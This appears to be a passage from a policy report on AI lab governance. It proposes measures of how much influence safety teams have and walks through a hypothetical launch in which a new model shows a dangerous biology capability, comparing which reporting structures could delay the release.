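| Recommendations overruled | How many safety recommendations executives reject, out of how many | Staff may stop recommending what they expect to lose |
| Releases delayed | How many releases the lab postpones for safety, and for how long | A lab that sets no date never records a delay |
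| Time to disclosure | Days from discovering an incident to telling those affected and the public | The lab may date the discovery too late |
| Tenure of safety heads | Months in the job, and the reason for leaving | A removal may look like a promotion |

The first two measures also ease the problem of small samples. If each release produced 20 serious findings, ten releases a year would produce 200. A lab could then detect whether the share of recommendations overruled had risen from 10% to 20%, using about a year of data from before the change and a year from after. In practice it would need somewhat longer, because findings about one model tend to be related and executives may reject them together.

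The number of recommendations a lab overruled can't be interpreted without the total number made. If a lab overruled none, its executives may be listening if staff made 40 recommendations, but if staff made only two, they may have given up. Outside evaluators with access to internal records could check whether staff raised concerns that never became formal recommendations.

There will never be enough cases to test tenure statistically, and the reasons for leaving can be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025) reports that Candela went from his internship to running the company's recruiting. He may just have wanted a change. But if several heads in a row leave within a year, directors should ask each of them why, without the chief executive in the room.

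### A hypothetical launch

In this invented case, a tester finds five days before a launch that a new model can guide a novice past a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The model does this in 3 of 20 attempts, and earlier models got the step wrong. Confirming the result would take eight days. The lab has announced the launch date, and a rival plans to launch the same week. The head of safety wants a two-week delay, and the chief executive has the final say.

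If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the people who trained the model hear about the problem within hours. By Saturday they have a new filter that blocks all 20 original attempts. This is probably the fastest fix under any of the four arrangements. But the head of research, who promised the launch date, has to judge whether a two-day-old filter is good enough. The chief executive may hear only that the team found a problem and fixed it.

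If the safety team reports to the general counsel, the first question will probably be what the lab's published framework requires. If 3 successes in 20 clearly cross a threshold, the lawyer has a strong argument for delay, because launching would break a public commitment that the law may enforce. If the framework is vague, the lawyer may advise careful documentation and let the launch proceed. TSPA's warning about the weak influence of teams under legal also applies, and the researchers might not start on a filter until Monday.

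A head of safety who reports to the chief executive can deliver a warning in full, and the chief executive can postpone the launch the same night. No other reporting arrangement can produce a delay so quickly. But the chief executive also announced the launch date and must answer to investors, and if they refuse to postpone, the head of safety has nobody else to ask.

Direct access to the board gives the head of safety someone other than the chief executive to appeal to. Suppose a launch is planned for Tuesday, and on Friday the head of safety calls the director who chairs the safety committee about a result. The directors have other jobs and need the result explained, so they meet on Sunday. They can stop the launch if they have the power to order a pause while they learn more, but if they can only ask for a report, they may read it after the model is out. Access to the board may also work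 without a call, because a chief executive who knows that the head of safety can reach the board has a reason to settle the matter first.

Protection from removal matters most in this last version. A head of safety who expects to be fired over a false alarm will wait until they are certain before calling the board, and by then the call will be three days too late.

The case is slightly biased against the research arrangement, because the problem appears late whatever the structure. Toner described safety teams across the industry that may get a product "a couple of weeks before a launch deadline". A team working alongside the researchers might well have found this problem a month earlier.

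An automatic hold would provide the missing three days, which none of the four arrangements does. Under this rule, a serious unresolved finding stops the launch until the chief executive signs a written decision to proceed and the board gets a copy. The chief executive could still launch on Tuesday, but would have to overrule the head of safety by name, and the lab would have to count this as an overruled recommendation even if the finding turned out to be a false alarm.
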